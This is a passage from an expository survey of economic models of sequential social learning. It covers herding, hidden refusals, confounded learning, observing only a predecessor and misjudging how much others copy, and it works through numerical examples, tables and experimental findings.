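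Rosenberg and Vieille prove that, under mild conditions, the same test for this standard applies whether people see the whole history or only the previous choice. When they see only the previous choice in the example with α = 1, the nth person is wrong with a probability close to 1/n, which adds up to about 12 mistakes in the first million choices.

### The conjecture of 1996

These results disproved a conjecture that the expected time until the crowd settles on the right action is infinite for every signal distribution. The 1996 draft of Smith and Sørensen's paper contained an example in which the expected time is infinite, although it is finite in one of the two states. Kavaler (2019), in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning*, credits the conjecture to that draft, while Hann-Caruthers and colleagues and *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* credit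 it to separate work by Sørensen from the same year.

The conjecture is false. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues found a counterexample in which very strong signals are common enough that the chance of a log likelihood ratio beyond x falls only like a power x^(−k). The chance of a run of n wrong actions then falls at least as fast as exp(−n^(k/(k+1))), and the expected time until the last mistake is finite. Rosenberg and Vieille's test gives many more counterexamples, including every distribution in the beta family with α below 1.

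The conjecture was still reasonable, since it holds for normal signals and for the simplest example of unbounded signals. Rosenberg and Vieille note that their condition fails "in many cases of interest".

Even when the expected time is finite for each distribution, there may be no deadline that works for all of them. Kavaler identifies groups of distributions that do share one. The condition depends on how likely the next person is to break an unbroken run of k identical actions when the run is right and when it is wrong. If the gap between these two probabilities always exceeds ψ/(k + 1)^ν, for fixed numbers ψ and ν between 0 and 1, then there is a single date by which each crowd in the group has a 99 percent chance of having made its last mistake. In the example with α = 1, the gap is almost exactly 1/(k + 1), which corresponds to ν = 1, so this example again falls just outside the condition.

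### Can anyone speed it up?

In the beta family, the expected number of mistakes could be finite for any α if someone could tell each person how strong a signal to require before dissenting. People would have to rely on their own signals more than is in their own interest, so that later people could learn more from their actions. Having only two actions therefore doesn't fully explain slow learning.

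Brandl and colleagues study a planner who sees all past actions, decides how much of this history to reveal to each person, and can offer a payment for taking one of the two actions. People know the policy and respond in their own interest. If α is 1 or more, the expected number of mistakes is infinite under every policy of hiding or revealing the history. This answers, for signals of this type, a question that Rosenberg and Vieille had left open.

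Accurate information about the past keeps the current person from making a mistake, but it also leads them to ignore their own signal, so the planner learns little from their action. Vague information has the opposite effects. Hiding some of the history can still help. In the crowd with rare conclusive signals, concealing the first person's choice from the second lowers the chance of an initial wrong herd from about 1/3 to about 7/27, because the first two choices are then independent. But when signals have these regular tails, hiding history can't make an infinite expected number of mistakes finite.

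Payments can do so, but only if the planner offers infinitely many people a reward for dissent that comes arbitrarily close to 1, the full value of choosing correctly. Brandl and colleagues prove that no scheme with a finite total of offers is enough, so people must believe the planner's promises however much they add up to. The planner rarely has to pay, however, because the offers apply only when the public belief is extreme, and dissent is rare then even with a reward. Brandl and colleagues also show that the expected payment can be as small as the planner likes.

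A similar conflict appears when people act repeatedly. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) studies a network whose members receive a new signal every period and see what their neighbours did in the previous period. The signals are bounded, but because new ones keep arriving, even an isolated person eventually learns the truth, with a chance of error that falls exponentially. The open question is how much a large network speeds up learning.

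Brandl proves that the learning rate of the slowest member stays below a fixed ceiling, regardless of the network's size, its connections or the members' strategies. To make mistakes very rare, members must go along with their neighbours even when their own signals disagree. But if they all do that too readily, they may stay with a wrong action forever. Selfishness can't fully explain the ceiling, which would apply even if a planner dictated every move. Brandl also shows that such a planner could bring every member close to the ceiling in a large, well-connected network.

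By contrast, dictating strategies does make learning efficient when people act only once, but by a weaker standard. That standard requires a finite expected number of mistakes, rather than an error rate that falls exponentially at an ever faster pace as the network grows.

### More than two possible states

With three or more states, people can overturn a wrong action without finding the right one, which can't happen with two. Unbounded signals are then more than people need to find the truth.

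Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3 and each person sees a normally distributed signal whose mean is the state and whose standard deviation is 1. A very high signal makes a person almost certain of state 3, and a very low one almost certain of state 1. But no signal makes a person almost certain of state 2. The best evidence for it is a signal of exactly 2, which raises a belief of one third to only 45 percent. Learning is therefore not guaranteed for all possible payoffs, because that requires unbounded signals, meaning that a single signal can make a person nearly certain of any state.

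*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that people can often learn without unboundedness, under a condition called excludability that depends on payoffs as well as signals. For any two actions a and b, some states make a strictly better and others make b strictly better. Excludability requires that, from any starting belief that allows for the states favouring a, a person could receive a signal that makes them as sure as we like that the state favours a rather than b. The same must hold with a and b swapped.

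Two versions of the three-state example show that, with the same signals, learning can fail or succeed depending on the payoffs. In the first, action a always gives a loss of ½, while action b gives a loss of 0 in state 2 and 1 in states 1 and 3. A person therefore chooses b only if they think state 2 has a probability above ½. If the three states start out equally likely, no signal raises the first person's probability of state 2 above 45 percent, so everybody chooses a forever and nobody learns anything. In the second version, a is better in state 1 and b is better in states 2 and 3. A person then needs to know only whether the state is 1, which very low or very high signals can settle, so learning succeeds.

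The crowd can learn the truth even when nobody would at first take the right action, so long as people can reject a wrong one. Kartik and colleagues simulate a crowd choosing among three actions, each best in one of three states. The true state is 2, but the crowd initially gives it a probability of only 10 percent. At first no signal would lead anyone to take action 2, so everyone takes action 1 or action 3. Neither can become permanent, because a high enough signal turns people away from action 1 and a low enough one turns them away from action 3. As the crowd switches back and forth, the mixture of high and low signals makes states 1 and 3 less plausible. Eventually the belief in state 2 is high enough for someone to take action 2, and the crowd settles on that action.

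The proof uses the same idea as the two-state theorem, that a crowd can stop learning only at beliefs where signals no longer affect anyone's choice. Learning succeeds if and only if, at every such belief, one action is best in all the states that people still consider possible. Excludability guarantees this, because if the action people were taking was wrong in a possible state, a strong enough signal could turn someone away from it, so signals would still affect choices. Kartik and colleagues prove that when the number of states is finite, excludability is also necessary for learning to succeed for every menu of actions. With two states, excludability reduces to unbounded signals.

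Excludability is simpler to check when the states are ordered. It holds if people's preference between any two actions changes direction at most once as the state rises, and if signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence both that the state is at least some value and that it is at most that value. Normally distributed signals always meet the evidence condition. Many economic models meet the preference condition, such as those where a better product always makes buying more attractive. The safe action above violates the preference condition because b is worse than a in state 1, better in state 2 and worse again in state 3.

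## What if refusals are never seen?

Everyone in the standard model sees every refusal, but in practice refusals often go unseen. A journal referee who knew that another journal had turned a paper down would lean towards rejecting it too, but the referee usually doesn't know. Someone who sees nobody waiting for a taxi can't tell whether cabs come often or whether the spot isn't a taxi queue. Both examples come from *Biased Social Learning* (2013), in which Herrera and Hörner study a crowd that sees investments (action 1) but has to guess at refusals (action 0).

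People arrive at random times, on average λ per unit of time, and decide on arrival whether to invest. The chance of an arrival in the next moment is constant, regardless of past events or which state is true. Everyone knows λ, today's date and the date of every past investment, but they can't see refusals, so they don't know their own place in the line. If a week passes without an investment, either no one came or everyone who came refused.

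### A belief that drifts and jumps

Take a short stretch of time dt in which the cutoff is c. Someone arrives with probability λdt and invests if their signal is above c. The chance of seeing no investment is therefore 1 − λ[1 − F1(c)]dt in state 1 and 1 − λ[1 − F0(c)]dt in state 0. Dividing the first by the second shows what silence does to the public odds. Apart from terms in dt², which are negligible, it multiplies them by

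1 − λ[F0(c) − F1(c)]dt.

Low signals are more common in state 0, so F0(c) is larger than F1(c) and the odds fall. As they fall, the cutoff rises, so the next arrival needs a stronger signal to invest. An investment immediately raises the odds to L+, by the same formula as in the standard model, because it reveals that someone came and that their signal was above the cutoff.

The slow fall and the sudden rise must balance on average because the public belief is still a martingale. Take the signals behind the halving rule, with a = ln 3, even starting odds and an investment that costs 1/2 and pays 1 in state 1. The first arrival invests with probability 0.634 in state 1 and 0.366 in state 0, or one half on average, and an investment would raise the belief by 0.134. The expected gain from investments is therefore 0.067 per expected arrival, and silence lowers the belief at the same rate at the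 start.

For these signals the odds after a silence of length t have a closed form. Writing s for e^(λt/2),

L = 3 × [(s + √3)/(3s + √3)]².

Time matters only through λt, the average number of people who would have come by then.

| Expected arrivals so far, no investment | Public belief in state 1 | Belief if someone invests now | Chance of silence this long, state 1 | Chance of silence this long, state 0 |
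|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.634 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.603 | 56.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.575 | 35.9% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.522 | 17.5% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.502 | 13.7% | 40.5% |
| no limit | 0.250 | 0.500 | 13.4% | 40.2% |

If the silence never ends, the belief tends to 1/4, the same lower limit as when everyone sees refusals. A single investment, however late, still brings the belief back above one half.

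When refusals are never seen, the chance that no one ever invests is (1/(1 + √3))², about 0.134, in the good state, and three times that, about 0.402, in the bad state. Each is the square of the first arrival's chance of refusing in that state, so it equals the chance that two people who look only at their own signals both refuse. When people can see refusals, the chances that no one ever invests are 0.154 and 0.461.

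The belief also keeps changing in a crowd that keeps investing. Each investment halves the cutoff, as in the standard model, but the cutoff rises again in the gap before the next arrival. Once it is close to zero, it rises by a factor of about 1.65 in a gap of average length. Ten investments in a row would divide the cutoff by 1,024 in the standard model, but with hidden refusals, ten investments late in a herd typically divide it by only about seven. So the belief never stops rising and falling by small amounts as it approaches 0.75.

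The public belief does converge, to the same two limits as before, so one crowd in four still settles on the wrong action. Hiding refusals changes only how crowds reach the wrong action. In the good state, 13.4 percent of crowds never start investing and 11.6 percent stop after at least one investment, compared with 15.4 and 9.6 percent when refusals are visible.

### Unbounded signals are still enough

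Herrera and Hörner prove that the belief converges to the truth if and only if signals are unbounded, as in the standard model. This is a little surprising in the bad state, because the useful evidence there comes from people with very low signals, and nobody sees them.

The proof handles a long silence in the same way that Bayes' rule handles a long wrong run of visible actions. With unbounded signals, some possible arrival would always invest, so an endless silence takes the odds L to zero and therefore has probability zero in state 1. The same holds from any date onwards, so in state 1 people keep investing forever. With equal stakes, the overturning principle implies that the odds are at least 1 after every investment, so the belief cannot converge to 0. It also cannot converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because silence and investments would still carry information there, so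 it must converge to 1.

In state 0, the public belief has zero probability of converging to 1, as before, so it converges to 0 and investments eventually stop. With bounded signals, silence cannot push the odds below the lower edge of the cascade region, and it has a positive probability of lasting forever even in state 1.

Hiding the refusals slows the change in belief very little in the example with densities 2x and 2(1 − x). When refusals are visible, an opening run of 49 moves the odds against state 1 from even to 99 to 1. If they are hidden, reaching the same odds takes a silence of about 54 expected arrivals. Each expected arrival during the silence adds 2c² to the odds, where c is the cutoff, and this is close to the 2 that a visible refusal adds once c is close to 1.

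All this depends on people knowing the arrival rate. Suppose the public odds are even and the signals are those in the table. A good project with 100 visitors a month attracts about 63 investors, and so does a bad project with 173 visitors. Someone who knew only the number of investors could not tell the two projects apart. Herrera and Hörner call this assumption crucial, along with the fact that only one of the two actions is hidden. If people know how many visitors arrived, they can then infer that those who weren't seen investing refused.

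Missing data interfere less with learning when people know how the data went missing. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) makes the same point for a different setting, in which each person sees a sample of earlier choices and some actions are more likely than others to be sampled. Bayesian observers can correct for this by giving more weight to the actions that rarely appear, so asymptotic learning still occurs.

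### Why a rising hazard ratio means more investment

The drop from 0.154 to 0.134 in the example illustrates a general result. If signals satisfy IHRP, so that higher odds before an investment always mean higher odds after it, Herrera and Hörner find that hiding the refusals makes it more likely in both states that somebody eventually invests. Hiding them makes this less likely if the hazard ratio falls throughout, and has no effect on the probability if the ratio is constant. The ratio seems to have entered the subject with this result. In the abstract of a 2009 draft, Herrera and Hörner already remark that the ratio's monotonicity determines whether the standard model has cascades.

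Their proof compares an infinite product with an integral, but there is an easier way to see it. In state 0 the odds L are a martingale, so every possible rise has to be offset by a possible fall. Suppose a visible refusal would take the odds from La down to Lb, and an investment would take them up to L+. For the game to be fair,

chance of a refusal in state 0 = (L+ − La)/(L+ − Lb).

When refusals are hidden, the odds fall gradually from La to Lb, and an investment along the way raises them to the L+ for the current odds, not the L+ for La. Under IHRP, L+ gets lower as the odds fall. The possible rises are therefore smaller and must happen more often to offset the same fall, so the odds are less likely to get from La to Lb without an investment.

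In the example with a = ln 3, one visible refusal lowers the odds from 1 to 0.58. When refusals are hidden, the same fall takes a silence lasting about 2.25 expected arrivals, during which L+ drops from 1.73 to 1.32. In state 0, the chance that someone invests before the odds fall that far is 36.6 percent when refusals are visible and 43.3 percent when they are hidden.

With exponential signals, as in the machine example, the hazard ratio is constant and an investment moves the odds to 2, whatever they were before. Starting from 1, the odds end up at either 2 or 0. In state 0 the odds are a fair game, so these two outcomes are equally likely whether or not people see the refusals.

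In the earlier example with a falling hazard ratio, L+ rises as the odds fall, and investments become rarer. When the state is bad and the odds start at 4/3, the share of crowds in which nobody ever invests is 24.8 percent if refusals are visible and 27.0 percent if they are hidden.

For state 1, Herrera and Hörner use the fact that an endless run without investment takes the odds to the lower edge in both models, and so changes them by the same factor. This step needs one more assumption, because a visible refusal can move the odds past the lower edge if the failure ratio K rises above its final value, and IHRP does not prevent this.

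This matters when the earlier bounded example of a cascade is reversed. Let the densities be f0(x) = 1 and f1(x) = [10 − 9(1 − x)²]/7. These signals are smooth and bounded on both sides, and H rises throughout, from 1/7 to 1. The lower edge is at odds of 0.7. If the odds start at 0.8, a single visible refusal lowers them to 0.62 and ends all investment, whereas during silence they can fall only as far as 0.7.

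| Chance that nobody ever invests, starting odds 0.8 | Refusals visible | Refusals hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 49.0% | 62.5% |
| State 0 | 62.7% | 71.5% |

Here hiding the refusals makes investment less likely in both states, even though the hazard ratio is increasing. Again, this is because the game is fair, so a visible refusal must be less likely because it causes a bigger fall in the public belief. The result is guaranteed if IFRP also holds, since no refusal can then cross the edge. The halving rule satisfies IFRP and has an increasing hazard ratio.

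If K is constant, hidden refusals allow learning to continue where visible ones would stop it. In the earlier example with power distributions, one visible refusal lowers the odds to the lower edge, 1/2, and ends all investment. If refusals are hidden, then as time passes without an investment, the odds fall towards 1/2 but never reach it, so someone with a strong enough signal may still invest. Starting from even odds, the chance that nobody ever invests in the good state is 18 percent with hidden refusals, compared with 25 percent with visible ones.

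### More investment and lower welfare

More investment might seem welcome, since the worry was that good projects would go unused. Herrera and Hörner compare the two models using a version with only one opportunity, such as a patent or a publishable proof, which goes to the first person to invest. Welfare is the expected payoff from the final outcome, which is either that someone invests or that no one ever does.

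Nobody in this game gains by waiting. If others act on arrival, a person who delays sees either no investment, which is bad news about the project, or an investment, which ends the game.

Under IHRP, hiding refusals lowers welfare. In the example with a = ln 3, it raises the chance of an investment by about 2 percentage points in the good state and 6 in the bad state. A good investment gains 0.5, a bad one loses 0.5, and the states are equally likely, so expected welfare falls from 0.077 to 0.067.

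The ratio is three to one because a crowd that never invests ends up at the lower edge, with odds of 1/3, where even the most favourable signal could not justify investing. The extra investments come from having fewer such crowds, so on average they are bad bets. A falling hazard ratio reverses the conclusion because hiding refusals then leads to more crowds that never invest and fewer of these bets.

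Each investor acts sensibly on what they know, but has no reason to consider that holding back would leave the decision to someone who might know more. With hidden refusals, expected welfare from an endless line of investors is 0.067, exactly what it would be if the first investor decided alone. With visible refusals, the endless line gives about 15 percent more. Perfect information would give 0.25.

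(The case where visible refusals overshoot the edge is again different. Hiding them reduces investment there, but it still lowers welfare, from 0.010 to 0.004, so in that example the welfare result survives even though the investment result does not.)

### When the opportunity is open to everyone

With many possible investments, a full comparison requires the chance of exactly one investment, exactly two, and so on. Finding the chance of two means summing over every date at which the first could have happened, repeating the calculation from the new belief each time. Herrera and Hörner could not find a formula for this even with the halving-rule signals, so they computed it numerically.

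With a = 1/4, small total numbers of investments are more likely when refusals are visible, and large ones are more likely when refusals are hidden. The two probability curves cross only once, so for every n, the chance of at most n investments is higher with visible refusals. They report the same pattern for other values of a. This agrees with the result for a single investment, but it is a computation for one family of signals, offered only as a sign that the simpler game is "not too misleading".

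### When people know only how many have invested

In Herrera and Hörner's model, silence is bad news because people know how much time has passed. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, remove that knowledge. Each person is equally likely to have any place in a line of n people and learns only how many earlier people have invested. They prove that a cascade on investing can occur, but a cascade on refusing cannot.

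Suppose everyone who saw a count of zero refused, whatever their signal. The count would then stay at zero in both states and would be no evidence for either. A person with a good signal should then invest, which contradicts the assumption. A higher count can't be worse news than zero, so a cascade on refusing can't start at a higher count either.

The arithmetic for signals that are right with probability p shows how close the decision can be. If everyone follows their signal until someone invests, the person in place i sees a count of zero with probability (1 − p)^(i−1) in the good state and p^(i−1) in the bad one. Averaging over all places and multiplying by the strength of a good signal gives the odds of the good state for someone with a good signal and a count of zero:

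[1 − (1 − p)^n]/[1 − p^n].

These odds are above 1 for every n, so the person invests. For p = 0.7, the odds are 1.48 in a group of three, 1.029 in a group of ten and 1.001 in a group of nineteen. A count of zero almost cancels a good signal in a large group, but never completely.

A known date removes this protection. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that someone who is probably late in the line and sees few investments can infer that many others have refused. Without the date, someone who sees a count of zero may be the first in line.

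People with good signals keep investing, so in a large population the number of investors is sure to reach the level at which people with bad signals join in, even if the project is bad. For p = 0.7, that level is two investors in a group of three, four in a group of ten and seven in a group of nineteen. Unlike in the standard model, the odds in favour of the project keep rising after the cascade has begun, because a higher count means that fewer people can have refused unseen. In a group of nineteen, the odds for someone with a bad signal who sees seven investors are only 1.54. If they see eighteen, nobody else can have refused, and the odds are 161.

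*When half the truth is better than the truth* (Guarino, Huck and Harmgart, 2008), an earlier version of the work, concludes that an agency, for example in health care, may do best to withhold some information from the public. In the model, publishing only the number of people who accept a treatment would rule out a cascade of refusals.

A laboratory experiment is a reason for caution about that advice. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck put 195 people into groups of three, ten or nineteen and asked each what they would do with every possible count and either signal, before telling them which case was theirs. They also proved that with a good signal and a count of zero, investing is the best choice whatever the others do. People made that choice 71 percent of the time in groups of three, but only 46 percent in groups of ten and 41 percent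 in groups of nineteen. In the two larger group sizes, more than half the time, people refused at a count of zero whichever signal they had.

Theory predicted that 59 percent of choices in the groups of nineteen would be investments, but Cavatorta and colleagues observed 37 percent. Someone in these groups with a good signal who saw no investors faced odds of 1.41 to 1 in favour of investing. This advantage was larger than in theory, because so many people with good signals had refused that a count of zero was weaker evidence against the project than the theory assumes. The slight theoretical advantage of investing in large groups could be part of the explanation for the shortfall, but people also seem to have read the absence of investors as though they knew they were late in the line.

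## Can learning fail in other ways when people differ, see less or misjudge one another?

If people want different things, the public belief can settle at a point where actions carry no information, even though everyone still uses their private signal. If people see too little of the past, beliefs can swing back and forth forever from one person to the next. If they misjudge how much others copy, they can become certain of something false.

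### Two groups of drivers

Smith and Sørensen use the example of a highway to show how different goals can block learning. Roadworks have changed the exits, and 70 percent of drivers are going to Houston and 30 percent to Dallas. In state 1, Houston traffic should keep right and Dallas traffic left, and in state 0 the sides are reversed. Each driver has a private signal about the layout and sees which lanes earlier cars took, but not where those cars were going.

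For example, suppose that missing a right-hand exit is twice as bad for any driver as missing a left-hand one. Houston drivers then take the right lane when their odds of state 1 are above 1/2, and Dallas drivers take it when their odds are below 2. Suppose also that the drivers get the unbounded signals with densities 2x and 2(1 − x), and that the public odds of state 1 are 4.35, a belief of 81 percent.

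| Drivers | Share of traffic | Take the right lane in state 1 | Take the right lane in state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 70% | 98.9% | 80.4% |
| Dallas | 30% | 9.9% | 53.1% |
| All | 100% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Both groups respond to their signals, but their responses cancel out. A car is equally likely to take the right lane in either state, so nobody learns anything from the lane it takes, and the public odds stay at 4.35. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

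The public belief is still a martingale here, and it still converges. The standard proof fails at a later step, which says that the belief can settle only if people have stopped using their signals. That step assumes that an action is informative whenever it depends on a signal, which is true if everyone wants the same thing. The overturning principle fails too, because a Dallas driver does not want to copy a Houston driver. No herd forms at a confounding point, and traffic keeps splitting between the lanes forever.

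### When such a point exists

Let c be the cutoff of the Houston drivers and d that of the Dallas drivers. The chance of seeing a car in the right lane is the same in both states if

0.7 × [F0(c) − F1(c)] = 0.3 × [F0(d) − F1(d)].

The left side measures how much the Houston drivers' choices reveal, and the right side how much the Dallas drivers' choices reveal. If missing either exit were equally bad, both groups would be indifferent at the same odds and have the same cutoff. The left side would then always be larger, and drivers would eventually learn the state from which lane was busier. Confounding therefore requires both opposite goals and some beliefs at which the smaller group responds to its signals enough more than the larger group to make up for its size.

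With these signals, that happens only if the two groups' points of indifference differ by a factor of more than 7/3, the ratio of the group sizes. In the example, they differ by a factor of 4. If missing a right-hand exit were less than about 1.53 times as bad as missing a left-hand one, there would be no confounding point.

Smith and Sørensen's bounded example uses the signals with density 1 in state 0 and ½ + x in state 1. Four fifths of people want their action to match the state, and one fifth want the opposite. The matchers are indifferent at odds of 1/2 and the others at odds of 1. When the public odds are between 2/3 and 1, both groups use their signals. At 2/3 the minority stops using its signals, so action 1 is evidence for state 1. At 1 the majority stops using its signals, so action 1 is evidence for state 0. Somewhere in between, action 1 must be evidence for neither state, whatever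 the sizes of the two groups.

| Public odds L | Chance of action 1 in state 1 | Chance of action 1 in state 0 | Odds after action 1 | Odds after action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 87.5% | 81.4% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 8/9 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 90.0% | 0.97 | 1.25 |

The confounding point is at odds of 8/9, where 7/8 of people take action 1 in both states. This is more than the four fifths who are matchers, because over half of the minority also take action 1.

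### Why the belief goes there

A confounding point matters because the belief can move towards it from other starting points. The table shows that the common action 1 moves the odds towards 8/9 from either side, while the rare action 0 moves them away. Very close to the point, action 1 cuts the remaining distance by 26 percent and action 0 multiplies it by 2.8.

These two effects cancel on average, as they must for a martingale (7/8 × 0.743 + 1/8 × 2.8 = 1). But each action multiplies the distance by one of these factors, and over many actions the product typically shrinks. Of eight people, typically seven choose 1 and one chooses 0, which multiplies the distance by 0.743⁷ × 2.8, or about 0.35. A belief near the confounding point therefore has a positive chance of converging to it.

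We can calculate that chance in this example. Higher odds before an action always mean higher odds after it, so the odds can't jump over a point where they would stay put. They would also stay put at 2, because neither group responds to its signals when the odds are 2 or higher. Starting from 1, the odds therefore remain between 8/9 and 2 and must converge either to 8/9, which is confounding, or to 2, which is ordinary herding. In state 0 the odds are a martingale, so their limit averages 1. This means 90 percent of crowds end up at 8/9 and 10 percent at 2. In state 1 the figures are 80 and 20 percent.

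Learning can fail in this way even when private signals are unbounded. In the highway example, the public odds of state 1 start at 1 and can never pass 4.35. If the state is 0, the odds converge to 4.35 in 23 percent of crowds, and the other 77 percent learn the truth. If the state is 1, the odds can't fall to zero, because the public would then be certain of the wrong state. They converge to 4.35 with probability one, so the public belief in the true state never exceeds 81 percent. Some drivers do receive very strong signals and act on them, but other drivers can't tell a well-informed Houston driver from a well-informed Dallas driver.

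### How easily confounding breaks down

*Fragility of Confounded Learning* (Wang, 2021) shows that changing payoffs can upset the exact balance that a confounding point depends on. In Wang's model, a shock that everyone can see changes the payoff from one action in some periods, and such periods keep recurring. A belief can then be a resting point only if actions are uninformative both with and without the shock. These conditions are two equations in one unknown, and Wang proves that they have no common solution for almost all signals and almost all shocks.

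Suppose the right lane has a toll on some days, equal to a tenth of the loss from missing a left-hand exit. The confounding point is at odds of 8.2 on those days and 4.35 on other days. A belief stuck at 4.35 would start moving again on the next toll day. A permanent toll would not help, because it would only move the confounding point to 8.2.

Other work suggests that confounding is more common. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026), everyone wants the same thing, but people see only how earlier choices turned out, not the choices themselves. For example, a parent may know how many children fell ill but not how many were vaccinated. Suppose the probability of illness is 0.9 for unvaccinated children and 0.2 for vaccinated children if the disease is highly infectious, and 0.8 and 0.1 if it isn't. If the vaccination rate is about 14 percentage points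 (exactly 1/7) higher when the disease is highly infectious, illness is equally common in both cases, so parents can't learn from it how infectious the disease is.

That gap in vaccination rates can arise only if parents have fairly good private information. With weak signals, most parents do whatever the public belief favours, so others can work out what they did and learn from the result. Better private signals therefore make social learning worse. In this example, learning succeeds from every starting belief if no signal can move a person from even odds to a belief below 36 or above 64 percent. If signals can move people further than that, learning fails from some starting beliefs.

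Danenberg and Wolitzky's other main example has a confounding point at even odds, whatever the strength of the signals. An action succeeds with probability 3/4 if it is correct and 1/4 if it isn't, and at even odds people are equally likely to be correct in either state. When signals are weak, the belief moves away from this point, because a slight lean one way leads nearly everyone to take the same action, which makes the outcomes very informative. When signals are stronger, a slight lean changes few people's choices, and the belief can converge to the point. This change happens once private signals alone can produce beliefs below about 30 percent or above about 70 percent. Just below that strength, people end up right from almost every starting belief. If signals are slightly stronger and the belief gets stuck at even odds, people are right only 60 percent of the time.

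This reverses the lesson of the boundedness theorem, since a crowd with weak bounded signals can learn the truth where one with precise unbounded signals fails. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) goes further for news that passes from person to person with errors. It finds that, for essentially all starting beliefs, people far enough from the original sources similarly cannot tell the states apart, even though they make no mistakes in their reasoning.

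### Seeing only the person in front

The public belief converges in all of these examples, but the beliefs of successive people may not converge if each person sees only the choice made just before their own. Çelen and Kariv analysed this case in 2004, and *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) describes the version tested in the laboratory.

Each person draws a number between −10 and 10, with all values equally likely. Action A pays if the sum of everyone's numbers is positive, and action B pays if it is negative. The first person chooses A if their own number is positive. If the second person sees A, they know that the first number was 5 on average, so they choose A unless their own number is below a cutoff of −5. If one person's cutoff is a distance t from zero, the next person's is a distance 5 + t²/20 from zero. The distances are 0, 5,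 6.25, 6.95, 7.42 and so on, approaching 10 without reaching it.

A person departs from the predecessor's choice only if their own number is beyond the cutoff, which has probability s = (10 − t)/20. In terms of s, the rule for the cutoffs becomes

next s = s − s².

The second person switches with probability 1/4, the third with probability 3/16, and the nth with probability close to 1/n. These probabilities shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite and the draws are independent, so switching never ends. It does become rare, with only about seven changes of direction on average between the thousandth person and the millionth.

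The right answer in this game depends on the signals themselves, not on a fixed state that people could discover. But the same cycling occurs in the standard model, where the state is fixed, if signals are bounded. In Herrera and Hörner's symmetric family with α = ½, the strongest signals are three times as likely in one state as in the other. When people see only their predecessor, the nth person overturns a correct choice with probability about 1/(2n) and a wrong one with probability about 3/(2n). Both probabilities have infinite sums over n, so the line keeps returning to the wrong action.

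When each person sees only their predecessor, the chance that the nth person is wrong falls towards 25 percent, and every crowd alternates between being right and being wrong for increasingly long stretches. The chance of a wrong herd is also 25 percent when people see the whole history, but then a wrong herd stays wrong forever and the other crowds eventually stop making mistakes.

The martingale argument requires later people to know everything that earlier people learned from past actions. Here each person knows one action and nothing that came before it, so the belief they hold before looking at their signal jumps between about 75 and 25 percent. Nobody in the line sees the full record, but an outside observer who did would have a belief that converges. In this example it would converge to the truth, because runs of wrong actions end more readily than runs of right ones.

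Unbounded signals solve this problem. With densities 2x and 2(1 − x), the nth person overturns a correct choice with probability about 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so people eventually stop making mistakes. Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues (2011) prove more generally that, when people see only their immediate neighbour's action, learning occurs from an ex ante viewpoint if and only if signals are unbounded.

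Real people follow a single predecessor less than the theory predicts. Çelen and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which people chose a cutoff before seeing their own number. The best cutoff always favours the predecessor's action, but people's cutoffs favoured it only 44 percent of the time and went against it 39 percent of the time. When the predecessor gave advice instead, which in theory carries the same information, people's cutoffs favoured the advice 74 percent of the time. A line of real people who see only actions would probably switch between actions more often than the model suggests.

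### Misjudging how much others copy

People can also fail to learn when they see every past action but misread what the actions mean. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) assumes that a share p of people see all past actions, while the rest see only their own signal. Nobody can tell which kind of person took a given action. Those who see past actions believe the share is p̂, which may differ from p.

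The people who act on their own signals supply new evidence forever, so the crowd learns the truth if p̂ is correct, even when signals are bounded. In the standard model, the odds against the truth are a martingale because the probability of each action cancels against the factor by which people update. If p̂ is wrong, the two no longer cancel, because the true probability depends on p and the updating factor depends on p̂. The odds are then no longer a martingale, and the belief can drift in either direction.

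Suppose that half of people see the past, and that anyone acting on their own signal is right 70 percent of the time. In a wrong herd, everyone who sees the past chooses wrongly, so 65 percent of actions are wrong and 35 percent are right. If those who see the past think only 20 percent of people do, they treat many copied choices as new evidence. Each wrong action multiplies their odds against the truth by 1.73, and each right action divides them by 2.33. Wrong actions are common enough that these odds grow by about 6 percent per person on average. People can therefore become certain of the wrong state, an outcome that has probability zero in the standard model.

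If people think instead that 80 percent see past choices, they dismiss too many choices as copying. In a correct herd, 85 percent of actions are right. Each right action raises the odds people give the truth by only 9 percent, while each wrong one still divides them by 2.33, so the odds fall by about 5 percent per person on average until the herd breaks. Wrong herds break in the same way, so the public belief never settles.

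Bohren proves that two thresholds exist, one on each side of the true share. If p̂ is below the lower threshold, beliefs settle on the truth in some crowds and on falsehood in others. If p̂ is between the thresholds, beliefs always settle on the truth, and if it is above the upper one, they fluctuate forever. For people who are right 70 percent of the time on their own, the formulas give these values.

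| True share who see the past | Falsehood can win if people believe the share is below | Beliefs never settle if people believe the share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 56% |
| 50% | 28% | 69% |
| 70% | 56% | 81% |
| 90% | 85% | 94% |

As copying becomes more common, a smaller misjudgment of how common it is can lead to a permanent false belief. When 90 percent of people see earlier choices, believing that only 84 percent do is enough. When fewer than about 29 percent of people see earlier choices, they can't become permanently convinced of a falsehood, even if they think that nobody copies.

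Bohren argues that if people underestimate copying, an agency running a public information campaign should publish evidence early, before a false belief becomes entrenched, and that a short campaign may be enough. If people overestimate copying, herds on the right action keep breaking, so the campaign has to continue.

Experiments do not settle which error is more common. Bohren cites one in which some participants had better signals than the rest and should have broken any cascade that their signal contradicted. They did so 65 percent of the time after two identical actions but only 15 percent after five or more, as if each copied action were new evidence. By contrast, *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* cites a meta-analysis of 13 experiments in which people would have earned more by giving others' choices more weight.

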